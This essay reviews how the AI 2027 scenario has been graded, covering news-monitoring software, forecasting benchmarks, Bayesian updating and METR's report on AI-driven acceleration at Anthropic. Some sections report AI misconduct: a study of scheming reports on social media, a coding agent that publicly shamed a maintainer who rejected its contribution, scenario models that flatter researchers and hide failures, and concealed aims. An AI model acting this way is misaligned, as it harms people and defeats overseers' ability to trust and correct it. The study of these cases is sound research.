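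The list of predictions also changed. The group removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the large miss on SWE-bench, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. It left out a prediction about the computing budget of DeepCent, the scenario's leading Chinese company, because there was too little data. It also began to estimate uplift separately for companies' internal models and publicly available ones. Dropping old predictions keeps the grade focused on the present, but the February and August figures therefore measure different things. Also publishing an August grade for the February list would have shown how much of the increase came from changing the list.

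Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) that AI had improved at longer coding tasks faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 over the first quarter, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The biggest error in August was about public opinion. AI 2027 included a survey measure of how prominent AI would be in Americans' minds, and the survey showed no progress. The group wondered if it should have chosen a better measure, since AI seemed to it much more prominent than a year earlier. People who work on AI are badly placed to judge how much everyone else thinks about it, though their impression may be right. Replacing an indicator with an impression after a miss also loses the benefit of having named the indicator in advance. A better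 argument for setting this result aside when forecasting dates is that AI doesn't improve more slowly because the public is paying less attention. The miss should therefore count in a grade for the scenario but not in an estimate of its pace.

The story's 2026 chapters had mixed results. The group considered the early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very accurate. In the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese Communist Party consolidates the country's AI projects and makes acquiring computing power a high priority. As far as the group could tell, this had not happened as of August. Its members said they aren't China experts but would probably have heard about it.

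Other details from the same chapter are harder to grade. The scenario puts the best Chinese models about six months behind OpenBrain's, and the group counted this as basically right because a combined index of benchmarks showed a gap of about seven months. The group called the scenario's 12% figure for China's share of computing power reasonable but admitted that it had no good estimate of the real share. The scenario also describes OpenBrain as secure against criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees by then. The group thought that OpenAI and Anthropic fell short of this because neither was yet secure against current AI agents, though the companies might do better if the standard covered only model theft.

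### Was a multiplier below 1 a failure?

AI 2027 describes faster progress than its authors expected. One of them, replying to the LessWrong essay *My AI Predictions for 2027*, put the scenario at roughly the 80th percentile for speed of progress, which leaves about a 20% chance of even faster progress.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's published medians for AGI give a rough idea of the pace each expected. In AI 2027, AGI arrives in the second half of 2027, about 30 months after publication. Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2028, or about 39 months if that means the middle of the year, and Lifland's was 2031, or about 75 months. Those dates imply progress at 0.77 and 0.40 times the scenario's pace. The measured pace of 0.75 is almost exactly what Kokotajlo's median implied and nearly twice what Lifland's did. The scenario was too fast, but that isn't evidence that Kokotajlo's odds were wrong.

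AI 2027 was unusual in erring on the fast side. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred over the 18 months to October 2026.

### Authors grading themselves

The people who wrote the predictions also chose which ones to grade, estimated several of the outcomes, and decided how to combine the results. This is most troubling for uplift, because they supplied the forecast, the revised starting point and the estimate of the current value, and no outside body publishes a figure to check these against.

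There is little sign that the group used this freedom to grade itself generously. It published a spreadsheet of its estimates, so others can redo the averages, and in February it gave the most prominence to the less favorable set of figures. But its grades tended to agree with its other forecasts. The low figure in February followed a year in which its members' timelines had lengthened, and the higher figure in August followed months in which they had shortened. The same news could have changed both the grades and the timelines, or the members could have read unclear evidence in line with their current views. Comparing the group's grades with those of outsiders, including an independent tracker of the scenario, can help show which explanation is right.

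Descriptive claims leave even more room for judgment. The AI Futures Project judged that AI's ability to help with biological weapons was on track, noting that OpenAI had raised its risk rating to "High" and that Anthropic had adopted a stricter level of safeguards. A reader of the post objected that both companies had acted as a precaution. Anthropic had only said it could not rule out the need for the stricter level, and the studies behind the decisions mostly tested how much AI helps novices. A precaution is weaker evidence than a measured ability, and the group's short comment did not distinguish between them.

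AI 2027 also predicted that AI systems in use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. The group named a possible counterexample, the "MechaHitler" episode of 2025, in which xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler. The prediction excluded behavior that users deliberately provoke, and Grok's behavior was partly provoked and partly spontaneous, so the group left the grade open.

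Several passages in AI 2027 were almost certain to prove correct. For example, the late-2025 chapter explains how developers train a model to follow a written specification of its behavior. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that this was already true when it published the scenario and called the prediction "an easy one". Such passages help readers follow the story, but counting them as correct predictions would inflate the scenario's score.

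A skill score solves this problem for probability forecasts by comparing them with a simple baseline, and a scenario could be compared with one too. The baseline might be a short document, written in April 2025, that extended every trend of the previous two years in a straight line and assumed no change in politics. It would get full marks for the passage on written specifications and probably do well on computing power. Neither grading includes such a comparison, so the multipliers show how closely events followed AI 2027 but not how much it predicted that the baseline would have missed.

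### One speed for the whole story

The AI Futures Project uses the multiplier to adjust the dates of the scenario's remaining events. In the scenario, the automation of coding leads to superintelligence during 2027. The group calculated that at 65% of the scenario's speed, this period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

The August update did the same for the automated coder, which would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's speed and in early 2028 at 60%. Both dates imply that the coder arrives about 20 months after publication in the scenario itself, since 20/0.75 is about 27 months and 20/0.6 is about 33.

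Stretching the calendar this way assumes that everything slows down by the same factor, but revenue ran ahead of the scenario while uplift fell far behind it. The later chapters depend on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, so an estimate of their timing should rely mainly on uplift, not on a general average that includes revenue and data centers. Stretching the calendar also ignores that elections and budget years keep their dates regardless of AI progress, so a delay of a year could put a different government in charge of the same decision.

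The group doesn't rely on the simple calculation alone. In February it allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In August, Kokotajlo moved his forecast for the automated coder only one month earlier because of the 75% figure. Such a small change is sensible because the method depends heavily on the choice of average.

New evidence soon cast doubt on the assumption of a steady pace. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Even in their most aggressive August model, they had put the chance of that level of acceleration below 4%.

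### Do the early chapters support the later ones?

A forecaster who predicted 2025 and 2026 well deserves more attention about 2027 than one who didn't. But the gradings mostly confirm that trends visible in April 2025 continued, such as better coding agents, rising revenue and larger data centers. Someone who expected AI to improve steadily for decades, with no runaway acceleration, would have predicted much the same. The match is therefore evidence against the view that progress was about to stall, but little evidence about whether AI will take over its own development and improve at a runaway pace.

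The AI Futures Project expected that, even at the end of 2026, it would be hard to be highly confident about whether that process would begin in 2027. The figures it listed to watch for by then are $55 billion in annualized revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation for the leading company, and an uplift of 1.9 in AI software research. Only the last of these directly measures the feedback loop. Anthropic's technical staff had reported a median uplift of 2 for coding before the February grading, but this doesn't meet the research figure, because research also needs computing power for experiments, which faster programming doesn't supply. One reader of the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* also doubted that success on coding tasks would carry over to software engineering, which involves much more than completing separate tasks.

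The story's ending depends on whether the AI systems pursue their developers' aims, which the gradings barely cover. Another reader of that copy pointed out that the group can grade benchmarks and revenue rigorously but can't grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. In AI 2027, the 2025 models sometimes flatter researchers and hide evidence of failure. Finding such behavior in today's models, or not finding it, doesn't show whether a far more capable system would conceal larger aims.

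The failed China chapter, in which Beijing brings its AI companies together, may matter more than its small place in the grading suggests. The later plot depends on a close race with China, which gives OpenBrain and the American government a reason to press ahead despite signs of danger. If Beijing hasn't brought the companies together, the race could be less close, or China could reach the same position by another route. A pace multiplier doesn't show whether an event is late or will never happen.

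## Can software watch the indicators in news and research papers?

The AI Futures Project's members graded their own scenario twice in six months. Software could look for evidence on the same claims every day, because language models can read far more news, company filings and research papers than any team of people. The software would still need supervision, because relevant documents are so rare that even an accurate system raises mostly false alarms, and because the number of reports about something is a poor measure of how often it happens.

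### From a document to an indicator

The group's list of figures for the end of 2026 included $55 billion in annualized revenue for the leading AI company. To watch for this, a system first collects documents from news sites, company filings and research archives. It removes duplicates, since many outlets print the same agency story. A classifier, often a cheap language model with short instructions, then selects the documents that might concern an indicator.

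A more capable model extracts a dated event from each of these: who did what, when, and according to whom. It has to separate the date of the event from the date of publication, because an article from December may give the revenue for October. It also has to distinguish forecasts from facts, or it will record a company's hope of reaching $55 billion as actual revenue.

The system then matches the event to an indicator, which can take judgment. In *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviews ten personal predictions and delegates much of the work to AI models. One was about AI playing Pokémon or a similar game at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. Software can find that Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps, but somebody still has to decide whether a typical ten-year-old plays better than that.

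A person should therefore confirm each match before the indicator changes. Keeping the evidence separate from the verdict also helps others check both. *The Wire* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's daily digest of AI news, quotes an archived copy of every article and connects it to the site's list of forecasts, but presents these items separately from graded results.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose 100,000 documents arrive in a month and 100 of them matter. A classifier flags 95% of the documents that matter (its sensitivity) and 2% of those that don't (its false-alarm rate). It therefore flags 95 of the 100 that matter and 1,998 of the other 99,900. Only 95 of the 2,093 alerts, or 4.5%, are for documents that matter, so a person has to read about 22 alerts to find each one.

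Precision is the share of alerts that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that the system finds. Raising recall to 100% would only increase precision from 4.5% to 4.8% here, while reducing false alarms would raise it much more.

| Filter | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier, 2% false-alarm rate | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| One classifier, 0.1% false-alarm rate | 95 | 100 | 49% |
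| Two classifiers in a row, unrelated errors | 90 | 40 | 69% |
| Two in a row, the second repeating 30% of the first's false alarms | 90 | 599 | 13% |

A second classifier is an easy improvement only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two language models may both misclassify the same misleading headline, and the last row shows how much of the benefit is lost when their mistakes overlap.

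Nobody sees the five documents that the first classifier missed, and reading a random sample of 1,000 rejected documents has only about a 5% chance of turning up any of them. A better test is to plant 100 documents known to matter and count how many get through, or to compare the alerts with a list of events that people compiled without the software.

The system is most likely to miss events that few people report, because the classifier can miss one document about an event and still catch another. If its errors are independent, it misses an event that appears in only one document about once in 20 times, and an event that appears in three documents about once in 8,000.

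### Forecasting protests from open sources

Monitoring systems are older than today's language models. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes two of them, GDELT and ICEWS, which turn news reports into structured records of political events. The team's own system, EMBERS, forecast civil unrest in ten Latin American countries. From November 2012 it processed tweets, news, blogs, exchange rates and other public data, and sent about 40 warnings a day to the American intelligence research agency that funded it. Each warning gave a date, a city, the group expected to protest, the reason and a probability.

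An outside organization, MITRE, did the scoring. Its analysts compiled a monthly record of actual protests from newspapers, and the graders paired warnings with events to get the best overall match. Precision was the share of warnings that were matched to an event, and recall was the share of events that were matched to a warning. Lead time was the number of days between a warning and the first news report of the event. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports the results.

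| Measure | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 | Target for month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time (days) | 3.89 | 7.54 | 9.76 | 7 |
| Precision | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Quality of match (out of 4) | 2.57 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

In the second year, precision rose sharply and recall fell, which is the usual trade-off. Some analysts preferred high recall and filtered the warnings themselves, while others, who studied one country, wanted only warnings they could trust.

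The lead times slightly overstate how early EMBERS gave warning, because a warning counted if it came before the news report, even if the protest had already happened. Many protests are also announced weeks ahead, and a large part of EMBERS worked by finding these announcements. During Brazil's mass protests of June 2013, about 68% of its warnings came from that part, and the system missed the initial rise in protests. Still, in 2013 it produced almost twice as many perfect matches as a baseline that used only the past frequencies of protests.

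An AI monitor could do equally well on product launches and data centers that companies have announced. But it will have much less data to train on than EMBERS, which had hundreds of protests a month, because many events in an AI scenario happen once or never.

### Scoring reports of AI scheming

A more recent project, *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), watches for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that an AI's developers or users don't share. This risk decides the ending of *AI 2027*. The project collected posts on the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. Each post had to mention AI, contain a word suggesting misbehavior or alarm, and include an image or a link to a chatbot conversation.

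| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Passed a quick screening by a language model | 183,420 |
| Scored at least 5 out of 9 for strength of evidence | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

The screening model had instructions to keep anything doubtful, while the scoring model, Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to choose the lower score when unsure. A score of 5 means that the post gives clear evidence and that an innocent explanation is less plausible, though the evidence may be partial or the behavior minor. An incident could qualify by showing only secrecy or only an unwanted goal. About three quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, and only one scored 8. In that case, a coding agent published a blog post shaming the maintainer of a widely used software library after he rejected the agent's contribution.

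Two experts graded 52 posts to test the scoring. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they agreed with each other at 0.70, and Opus 4.6 agreed with their combined score at 0.77. The higher figure doesn't show that the model is a better judge than a person, because a combined score contains less noise than one expert's, and the researchers had picked Opus 4.6 as the best of nine models on those same posts. A sample of 52 is also too small to reveal a low false-alarm rate. If the model wrongly passed 0.25% of the posts it should have rejected, about 460 of the 895 reports would be false.

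The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the screening rose by a factor of only 1.7, so growing discussion of the subject can't explain the whole increase. But the study doesn't measure how much people were using AI agents. If use had grown fivefold, the number of incidents per hour of use would not have risen. People may also have begun to attach better evidence to their complaints.

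### Reports are not events

News coverage makes such counts even less reliable, because it depends on what editors find interesting as well as on how often incidents happen. If reporters cover 10% of incidents in one year and 40% in the next, the count quadruples even if the number of incidents stays the same. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that existing databases of AI incidents draw heavily on news stories, which favor novel, emotional and deadly incidents over technical failures that hurt nobody.

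Several articles copied from one story can look like independent confirmation. If a certain kind of report is wrong 20% of the time, three independent reports would all be wrong only 0.8% of the time, but three newspapers' rewrites of one agency story would all be wrong 20% of the time. Comparing wording catches exact copies but misses rewritten ones. Shaffer Shane and colleagues grouped similar texts, then merged groups that involved the same AI product and the same action within 60 days, and then checked 14 widely shared incidents by hand. For news, a system also needs to trace each article to its original source, which may be a single anonymous employee.

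Software can't find facts that nobody has published. The AI Futures Project had this problem when it graded the scenario's predictions about training runs. If companies announced only one very large run in five, the lack of an announcement would be very weak evidence that no run had taken place. The software should then record the indicator as unknown, because recording it as unchanged would treat secrecy as evidence of slow progress.

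### Automatic questions and answers

Software can also write forecasting questions and settle them. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 2,500 texts as starting points, including 1,800 news articles found through GDELT. The agents searched the web and drafted 14,073 questions. Other agents rated the drafts, and only those with top ratings for quality, clarity and ease of settlement remained. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions about events in late 2025.

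In January 2026, three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro each judged all 1,499 questions, and a fourth, running on Claude Opus 4.5, settled the 131 where they disagreed. An expert then settled a random 100 by hand. On those 100, the software had given two wrong answers and failed to void two questions that had no valid answer. The estimated error rate was 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%. The expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question, so settling all of them by hand would have taken about 325 hours.

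Incorrectly recorded outcomes hurt confident forecasters most. Someone who correctly gives 95% to an event has a Brier score of 0.0025. If 2% of such outcomes are recorded incorrectly, that forecaster's average rises to 0.0205. That increase of 0.018 exceeds the gap between the two best models in the study, Gemini 3 Pro at 0.134 and GPT-5 at 0.149. The errors affect every forecaster, so they distort the ranking less than the scores. Gemini 3 Pro, which won the comparison, also settled the questions, so it could have marked its own misreadings correct. The human check found too few errors to show whether this happened.

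Negative answers were the hardest to establish. A US attack on Greenland would be widely reported, so a lack of news is enough to conclude that it didn't happen. But an obscure bureaucratic step can happen without making the news, which is why the Gemini agents were wrong about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions lists. Many indicators in AI governance, such as a changed clause in a company's safety policy, can go unreported too. The agents also struggled with search forms and long PDF files, where such facts are often found.

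Soru and Marshall (2025), in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, had software choose the events as well. Their system extracted trends from about 45,000 articles published over the six months to February 2024 and wrote 150 forecasts on 15 topics. Eight months later, an automatic fact checker identified which had come true, and a manual check confirmed all 150 results. The researchers dropped forecasts of things that had already happened, used half of the rest to adjust the system's probabilities, and tested it on the remaining 72.

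The system's Brier score was 0.186, compared with 0.236 for the language model GPT-4o on its own and 0.25 for always saying 50%. The comparison doesn't include a forecaster who always gives the overall frequency of the events as the probability. If a quarter of the events had happened, that forecaster would have scored 0.1875, almost the same as the system.

An automatic scorecard can also go wrong for months before anyone notices. In July 2026, World Monitor, a website that publishes AI-generated forecasts, reported a Brier score of 0.202 on 32 forecasts. According to its founder's update to Habib (2026), *We Grade Our Own Forecasts*, the site withdrew the figures in October after an audit found that the software had recorded some outcomes without reading the data that decided them, counted some forecasts more than once, and scored some on a later probability than the one first published.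 Using later probabilities usually improves the score. For example, someone who gives an event 60% at first and 95% the day before it happens would score 0.0025 instead of 0.16.

### An independent tracker of AI 2027

One person with no connection to the scenario's authors runs a public tracker of 53 predictions from *AI 2027*. Each prediction has its own page with the original claim, the evidence for and against it, and what would change its status. AI agents gather evidence and draft updates, at first monthly and later weekly, and the tracker's creator approves every change of status. In April 2026, the statuses were as follows:

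| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three labels cover 27 predictions, or 51%, but that percentage is not a score. It would rise to 61% without the nine untestable predictions, and to 87% without the "emerging" ones as well, even though the evidence would be the same. "On track" is itself a forecast, and only 14 predictions had come true. There is also no label for a failed prediction, so one that missed its date can stay "behind" indefinitely.

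A confirmed prediction gets the same label whether it was safe or risky. Fourteen confirmed predictions would be impressive if a well-informed person in April 2025 had given each a 20% chance, but unremarkable if that person had given each a 95% chance. To turn the tracker into a scoring system, its creator would need a deadline and a probability for each prediction.

According to the creator, predictions about security and government are coming true early, while most predictions about capabilities are running late. The main example of an early one is Anthropic's report that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws by itself, about a year before an AI in the scenario could do so. The pattern may be real, but the two kinds of prediction are tested differently. A single striking incident can confirm a predicted risk, while a benchmark prediction requires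 a particular score by a particular date. Incidents also get more press coverage than benchmark scores.

### Testing models on events they already know

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so researchers often test AI forecasters on past events. A model may then remember what happened rather than predict it. In *LEAF*, Tan, Parmar and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict share price movements. On average, the models performed 147% better for periods covered by their training data than for later ones.

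Web search can also reveal the answers, because an article may have the wrong date or describe earlier events in hindsight. When 47 specialists checked 500 news items collected by an automatic search, they found that 8.6% contained information from after the supposed date of the forecast and only 61% had the correct publication date. Tan and colleagues then kept only items on which two fact-checking agents agreed, which reduced the leaks to 1.6% and raised the share of correct dates to 81%.

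Even at low rates, the risk of a leak grows with the number of items a forecast draws on. With ten items and independent errors, the chance of at least one leak is 59% at the first rate and 15% at the second. Soru and Marshall's test faced this risk because they wrote their forecasts in February 2024 but took the probabilities from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released that May. The result therefore depends on how well they kept later news out of the searches.

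Asking a model trained in 2026 to "predict" the AI benchmark scores of 2025 has the same problem, because its training data may already include them. The safest method is to collect forecasts now and wait for the outcomes. As a compromise, Bosse and colleagues saved the results of their web research in October 2025, before most of the outcomes were known. They could then test newer models on the same evidence, which is fair as long as the newer model's training data also ends before the outcomes.

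### AI forecasters and professionals in late 2026

On ordinary questions, the best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as professional forecasters. Metaculus compares ten professionals, as a team, with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions, and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It picks the bots by their results on other questions, so that luck on the shared questions doesn't affect which bots are chosen. In spring 2026 the professionals led by 1.25 points per question, but the plausible range ran from a lead of 4.87 to a deficit of 2.37. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

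The gap was even smaller in the summer, at 0.26 points, though single bots remained weaker than the team. Wilson reports that four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, compared with nine in the spring. Adding more bots did not help, and a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by 12.08 points because the weak ones lowered the average.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he said they were close. At the time, a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, and AI agents held five of the top ten places.

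The main dispute is over ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions from prediction markets. But the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

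Good Judgment disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. The company sells human forecasting and so has a stake in the answer, but it points out that some of the "market questions", such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered with little more than a database. The systems might also be copying the market prices they see, as GPT-4.5 seemed to do in an earlier round, when its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

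*The copier line*, an analysis of the ForecastBench results, tests the second objection by calculating the score a forecaster would get by repeating the price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than that, so most would have scored better by copying. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median did significantly better, by 0.022 and 0.017 on the Brier score. The uncorrected test is reasonable for these two entries because other people had singled them out beforehand. Cassi's system was therefore probably doing more than copying the price.

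Bots may already be better than professional forecasters at predicting quantities, and many AI indicators are quantities. In the spring Metaculus contest, bots beat the professionals by 3.47 points on numerical questions and lost by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions. There were only 21 numerical questions, and Metaculus advises against giving the difference much weight.

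## How should new evidence change the odds between scenarios?

Bayes' rule determines how much probability a forecaster should shift from one scenario to another when an indicator moves. The forecaster multiplies each scenario's current probability by the chance of the observation if that scenario is true, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the new probabilities add up to 100%.

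Suppose a forecaster has three scenarios, in which AI progress is fast, moderate or slow. An AI company then announces that its systems have finished a month-long research project without human help.

| Scenario | Probability before | Chance of the announcement | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20% | 0.50 | 0.100 | 46.5% |
| Moderate | 50% | 0.20 | 0.100 | 46.5% |
| Slow | 30% | 0.05 | 0.015 | 7.0% |

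The fast and moderate scenarios now each have a probability of about 47%, and the slow one has fallen to about 7%. The announcement was 2.5 times as likely under the fast scenario as under the moderate one, and this likelihood ratio raised the odds of fast to moderate from 2:5 to 1:1.

Only the ratios between the three chances affect the result. If the chances had been 0.05, 0.02 and 0.005, the forecaster would have ended with the same percentages, even though the announcement was very unlikely under every scenario. Such a surprise suggests that the right scenario is missing from the list. Suppose the forecaster had kept 5% for "something else", shrunk the other three in proportion, and given the announcement a 30% chance under "something else". The probability of "something else" would then have risen to 42%.

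### Counting the same evidence twice

The next day, a newspaper reports the company's announcement. A forecaster who treats the article as a second observation and applies the same three chances again gets about 71% for the fast scenario, 28% for the moderate one and 1% for the slow one. These figures are wrong because they count the announcement twice. The forecaster should instead use the chance of the article appearing given both the scenario and the announcement. Newspapers would cover such an announcement in any of the three scenarios, so the odds should stay where they were.

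Most indicators overlap only partly, which makes it harder to tell how much a second one adds. *Belief at Risk* (Dixon, 2026), a method for tracking financial risk, discounts evidence by raising its probabilities to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5 for the second observation, the fast scenario would rise to about 60%. Choosing the power requires judgment. The method also uses a language model to estimate the probability of each market condition directly, and those estimates may already reflect how common each condition is. If so, multiplying them into existing beliefs would count that background knowledge twice.

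Forecasters can easily count the same evidence twice when they list reasons for changing a forecast. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues cited three reasons for moving their dates earlier: a new version of METR's time-horizon measurements, results for three new models, and a shorter estimated doubling time for those horizons. The shorter doubling time came largely from the new version and the new models, so it was not separate evidence.

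Agreement between methods can also be misleading when they rely on the same model. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* used time horizons, coding uplift and revenue to estimate when AI would automate coding. The three dates were similar, which the update described as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. But all three methods fed into one model of how AI speeds up research, so an error in that model could affect all three dates. Less than three months later, evidence appeared that was very unlikely under the model.

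### Agreement before a fork

An observation changes the odds between two scenarios only if it is more probable under one than the other. The race and slowdown endings of *AI 2027* share every event up to the vote on whether to press ahead. Any benchmark score or revenue figure predicted in the shared chapters is therefore equally probable under both endings, a likelihood ratio of 1, so years of accurate predictions might not show which ending is more likely.

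Such evidence can still make both endings more likely relative to futures outside the tree. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to the race ending, 10% to the slowdown ending and 70% to everything else. The forecaster then sees evidence that had an 80% chance of appearing if the shared story was true and a 20% chance otherwise. The probabilities of the two endings rise to about 42% and 21%, but the race ending is still twice as likely as the slowdown ending.

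To tell the two endings apart before the vote, the forecaster needs evidence about something their shared story leaves open, such as how a company reacts to smaller warning signs. For example, a company might delay a model over a safety concern. If such a delay is twice as likely in worlds that later slow down, and the slowdown ending was half as likely as the other beforehand, the two endings become equally likely.

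### Filtering a simulation model

A simulation model produces thousands of runs instead of three scenarios. The simplest way to update it is to keep the runs that match what has happened and discard the rest. This is Bayes' rule with the evidence given a probability of 1 under each matching run and 0 under the others. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 runs reach a milestone by the end of 2027, which gives a forecast of 20%. If 400 runs match this year's measurements, and 300 of those reach the milestone in time, the forecast rises to 75%.

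Each further constraint leaves fewer runs. With 400 left, chance alone gives the 75% a standard error of about 2 percentage points; with 20, it would be about 10. A faster computer solves that problem by producing more runs, but it can't fix errors in the measurement, because a strict filter treats the measured value as exact.

A model might give a 95% chance that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2, and a 5% chance that the factor is 1.7. Evaluators then report a figure of about 1.7. They would report this half the time if the true factor were 1.7, and 5% of the time if it were 1.2. Bayes' rule puts the chance of 1.7 at 34%, while a strict filter puts it at 100%. The lower the probability a model assigns to a result, the more this difference matters.

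### METR's report on Anthropic

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project had to update on such a result. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that METR takes no payment for such work, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

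METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published on November 5. Its main public evidence is an index that combines the results of many benchmarks, most of which have clear goals and checkable answers. Anthropic's scores on the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. According to a Chinese-language summary, 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the annual gain went from about 15 points to about 29.

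METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably contributed when it began in late 2025.

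Part of this evidence was already known. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had recently reported speedups of at least 1.5 and about 1.7, and that the estimate reached 1.9 when more internal models were added. Because the three figures overlap heavily, someone who had already taken Anthropic's numbers into account should have updated only on the extra models, METR's guess about AI's share, and outsiders' examination of the data.

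### The revised dates

Lifland and colleagues converted METR's estimates into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI alone. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 in a 1.9-fold overall speedup gives nearly the same figure (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). At the two ends of METR's informal range for the overall speedup, 1.3 and 3, the same calculation gives 1.24 and 2.6.

The five-month lead over AI 2027 comes from reproducing the scenario's trend with the group's current model, where AI's contribution doesn't reach 1.7 until around April 2027. This gives a pace multiplier of 24/19, or about 1.26, although the group's general grade in August was below 1. Kokotajlo's version of the model produced the August forecast that gave such a speedup less than a 4% chance.

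The new forecasts focus on when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, all the authors thought it would probably arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AGI would arrive before 2028.

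They used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Model runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
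| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The first date moves later if the runs must also have a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026. A run already at 1.2 in May needed a smaller increase by November, so it was growing more slowly than most of the runs that passed the first test. An earlier measurement can be as useful as a new one, because two runs with the same speedup today can differ next year if they reached it at different rates.

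The five methods in the table do not provide five independent pieces of evidence, because several depend on METR's report or on what Anthropic says about its own staff. An error in those sources would affect those methods together.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them relied on redacted material. The public can see the curve behind the 1.9, as 新智元 notes, but has much less evidence for the 80%, and the 1.7 depends on both.

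The redacted evidence still deserves some weight because METR's staff saw it. Mowshowitz thinks they had not expected to find much acceleration, which makes confirmation bias less likely. But METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders therefore have to treat the 80% as informed opinion with a wide margin of error.

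### One company and the field

The estimated speedup falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If AI accounted for 80% of a 1.4-fold speedup, its contribution would be 1.32, just above the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

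In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) cites Google DeepMind's recovery as further evidence against a runaway lead. Its latest public models had largely caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, although many people, including Tadepalli, had expected those two companies to stay ahead because of their better internal models. The evidence is modest because, as Tadepalli acknowledges, public releases don't show how far apart the internal models are.

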